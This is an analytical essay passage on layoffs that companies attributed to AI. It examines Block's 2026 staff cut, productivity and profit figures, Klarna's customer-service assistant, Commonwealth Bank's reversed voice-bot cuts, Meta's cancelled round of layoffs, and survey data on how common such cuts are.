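In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, chief executive Jack Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that a much smaller team with AI tools could "do more and do it better", and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Block's cut was more than 40%, while a human-resources executive at Meta had projected a cut of 25% or more.

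Block had measured some gains from AI before it cut staff. In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said that output per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that a lending-risk model that used to take a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time. Much of the credit went to Goose, an agent that Block built on large language models and had used internally for about 18 months.

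If each engineer produces 40% more, a company can do the same engineering with about 29% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.4). Block cut its whole staff by about 40%, so each remaining person would have to produce about 67% more to keep output the same. Ahuja gave no figure for lawyers, support staff or anyone else who doesn't write code. Like Meta's executives in January, Block's leaders were counting on gains they had not yet seen, or on doing less work.

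Block planned to do less. Dorsey's letter promised "extreme focus" on four things. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Dorsey had worked out the "minimal number of people" needed to run the company. Ahuja said no percentage target came from the top, and that leaders built their plans around keeping the platforms reliable, complying with the law and continuing to develop products. These accounts are compatible, but a company can reduce the number of people it needs by dropping projects as well as by automating them.

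In The Guardian's *Current and former Block workers say AI can't do their jobs* (2026), seven current and former Block employees disputed that AI could replace staff on this scale. Several of them found the tools helpful, which makes their objection more credible than a blanket dismissal. But seven people, some of whom had just lost their jobs, are a small and unrepresentative group.

### Block's results since the cut

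In May, Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) reported that code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level by mid-April. AI tools reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes in early April. One of them, Builderbot, was making 15% of all changes with almost no human involvement beyond deciding whether to release them.

The average can rise without anybody working faster. If 60 engineers each submit 12 changes a month and another 40 each submit five, the average is 9.2. Laying off the second group raises it to 12, a 30% gain. This can't explain all of Block's increase, but it could explain some of it. Block also didn't say how many changes reached users as features, the figure that made Meta's code output look much less impressive.

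Block's reliability figures look better than Meta's, but it did not publish its total number of incidents. Its rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. Incidents per change fell at Meta as well, while the total rose. Block's total would also have risen if its changes had more than tripled over the year (1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3). Most of that quarter came before Block's layoffs, though the company wrote that the rate had kept improving in the two months after them.

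Block was growing by the autumn. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that adjusted operating income, the company's preferred measure of profit, had risen from $480 million to $923 million in a year. Gross profit grew 22%.

Block's results don't establish that AI was filling the gap left by departed staff, although 商傳媒, a Taiwanese business outlet, took such results as a sign of this in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40%. Block expects the February cuts to save $800–900 million a year, or $200–225 million a quarter. Even if Block had already realized all of those savings, they would explain only about half of the $443 million rise.

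As Block lent more, its losses on transactions, loans and other money customers owe also rose, by 66% to $602 million, although Ahuja described repayment on Cash App's short-term loans as strong. No evidence links those losses to the layoffs, but bad loans can take some time to show up, so two good quarters are only an early test of whether Block kept enough people to manage risk.

Block's spending on product development fell 11%, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒. That is a smaller drop than one might expect with about 40% fewer staff. Block may have cut more heavily in other departments, or higher pay and AI bills may have offset part of the saving.

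According to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), Block rehired about four of the people it had let go, one of whom said that Block's leaders had blamed a clerical error. The rehires amount to 0.1% of the jobs cut.

Block cut staff again on 4 November, telling employees in customer operations, risk operations and a unit that handles learning and content that it was eliminating roles. It did not disclose how many, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, the entertainment site Baller Alert's summary of a Business Insider report. The internal notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI by name. Block had promised a single round of cuts, and in February Dorsey had defended one deep cut on the grounds that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Meta had planned its own second round for November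 but dropped it.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna had much better measurements than Block, because customer service produces a record of every conversation. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents. Klarna compared the assistant's work to that of 700 full-time agents, but it did not lay off 700 employees, because most of its human agents worked for outside contractors.

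In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, though many retellings treat the recruiting as proof that the automation failed. By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, above the original figure. Most of the work stayed automated, but Klarna had overestimated how many conversations customers would be content to have with a machine.

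Its early measurements could easily have missed this. If the assistant handles the simple two-thirds of chats well, average satisfaction can look fine even when customers with disputed payments can't get anyone to understand the problem. Repeat enquiries can also fall either because customers got an answer or because they gave up.

Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts more completely, but on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant, and let the 45 people choose whether to stay.

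The bank found its mistake within weeks because unanswered calls pile up immediately, and it could fix it cheaply because the 45 jobs were only about one in a thousand of its jobs. A software company that loses the people who understand its systems may not notice for a year, and by then those people work elsewhere. So the fact that Block has rehired very few people is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

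### Is AI the real reason?

Critics charge that companies name AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Executives have a motive to do this, because blaming AI makes them look forward-thinking and spares them from answering for having hired too many people. Fortune (2026) reported that Block's shares rose by more than 20% in early trading after the company announced its job cuts.

The jump doesn't prove that investors believed Block's AI explanation, though. The expected annual saving was about 40% of Block's adjusted operating income for 2025, and shareholders would have welcomed that whatever reason Block gave.

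Block had other reasons to cut. Its workforce grew from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 three years later, according to figures from an X user cited by The Decoder. Dorsey has admitted that Block hired too many people during the pandemic and built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes a restructuring under way since 2024 while the share price lagged. Dorsey did not give AI as his reason for one of those earlier rounds, at the music service Tidal. He told staff there that the company needed to "build like a startup again", Fortune (2024) reported.

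Ahuja answered the charge by citing gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019, stayed there while Block hired, and reached $1 million in 2025. She expected about $2 million in 2026. Most of that last increase comes from the smaller headcount. Block forecast $12.2 billion of gross profit for 2026, which is about $2 million each for 6,000 people and $1.2 million each for 10,000. If profits held up, the ratio would have nearly doubled even if the remaining staff had used no AI.

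Her earlier figures are more persuasive. At the 2019 ratio, Block's 2025 gross profit of $10.4 billion would have supported nearly 21,000 employees, but Block had about half that many. By its pre-pandemic standard, Block was no longer overstaffed when it made the cut, so over-hiring can't be the whole explanation. But lending can grow without many more people, so the rise in gross profit per employee isn't all due to AI either.

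Dorsey's emphasis seems to have shifted from AI to management structure. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported in early December that he attributed the 4,000 dismissals to a chain of command that slowed information down and to an organizational model with fewer managers. Alexandr Wang made much the same case for small teams at Meta in 2025. The argument may be a good one, but it doesn't depend on recent AI, and a company could have acted on it in 2015.

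Dorsey's claims now also serve as advertising for Block, though that doesn't make them false. In August he argued that other businesses could copy Block's approach, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. By November Block was offering its internal agent tools to other companies under the name Builderlab, and it expected its first direct revenue from AI tools that quarter.

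An outsider could test a company's explanation by checking who does the work a year later. If agents do it, AI was a real reason for the cuts. If contractors or cheaper staff abroad do it, the company has mainly moved the jobs. If nobody does it, the company has dropped the work, which may be sensible but isn't automation. A second test is whether the cuts fell on teams where the tools had been shown to work. Klarna passes the first test for most of its chats, while Commonwealth Bank failed it within weeks. Block has published too little about which jobs it cut to judge, and Meta would not say which teams were shrinking.

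When a company says it cut staff because of AI, it can also mean that AI is expensive. Li justified Meta's layoffs partly as a way to make room in the budget for chips, and that reason would make sense even if no agent had ever done an employee's job.

### How common are such layoffs, and how often do companies reverse them?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. It attributed about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million cuts in 2025 to AI, or less than 5%. Because the count relies on employers' stated reasons, it includes cuts that companies falsely blame on AI and misses those where they don't mention AI's role. It also tracks announcements rather than departures. A count like this would still include Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs after the bank restored them, but would never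 have included Meta's November round.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by surveying executives in confidence. It covers almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. That is far smaller than the cuts at Block and Meta, though the average could include a few companies that cut very deeply. The survey also predates both layoffs and the much stronger agents of late 2026, so it may already understate the effect.

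Data on how often companies reverse such cuts is worse. Visier, which sells workforce analytics software, examined employment records from more than 100 companies in 2025 and found that about 5% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. These records show actual rehiring, which makes them better evidence than asking managers whether they regret layoffs. But they cover layoffs for any reason, and Visier's customers are not a random sample. The 5% also doesn't measure reversals directly. It would miss Klarna's, because Klarna recruited new people instead of rehiring former staff, and it would include a laid-off engineer who returned to a different job.

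### What sets Meta apart

Block laid off 4,000 people, and Commonwealth Bank told 45 that it was cutting their jobs, before either company learned how the work would go without them. Zuckerberg cancelled Meta's November round of layoffs before anyone lost a job in it, so the cancellation, unlike Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, can't be counted as a failed attempt to replace staff with AI.

Cancelling also cost Meta less, relative to its profit, than it would have cost Block. Block's expected savings were worth about 40% of a year's adjusted operating income, and without them Dorsey would have given up a large part of the improvement he had promised investors. Laying off another 12,000 people at Meta, at the assumed $400,000 each, would have saved about 6% of its 2025 operating profit, an amount that a change in the price of memory chips could offset.

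Meta also risked a bigger political reaction. Gergely argues that mass layoffs for the sake of AI at one of the largest American technology employers could have prompted stricter job protections or new taxes on AI, particularly just after Meta lost a major lawsuit over harm to children. He thinks Meta's leaders never considered this, so the risk works better as an argument against the plan than as an explanation of what they did.

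Meta also builds its own AI models, and none of the other three companies depends on doing so. Block's agent runs on top of large language models, and Klarna built its assistant with OpenAI. When a better model comes out, they can use it without collecting the data to train it. Meta needed to collect that data, so it had other work for people it had removed from their teams. At Block, engineers the smaller organisation didn't need generally had to leave.
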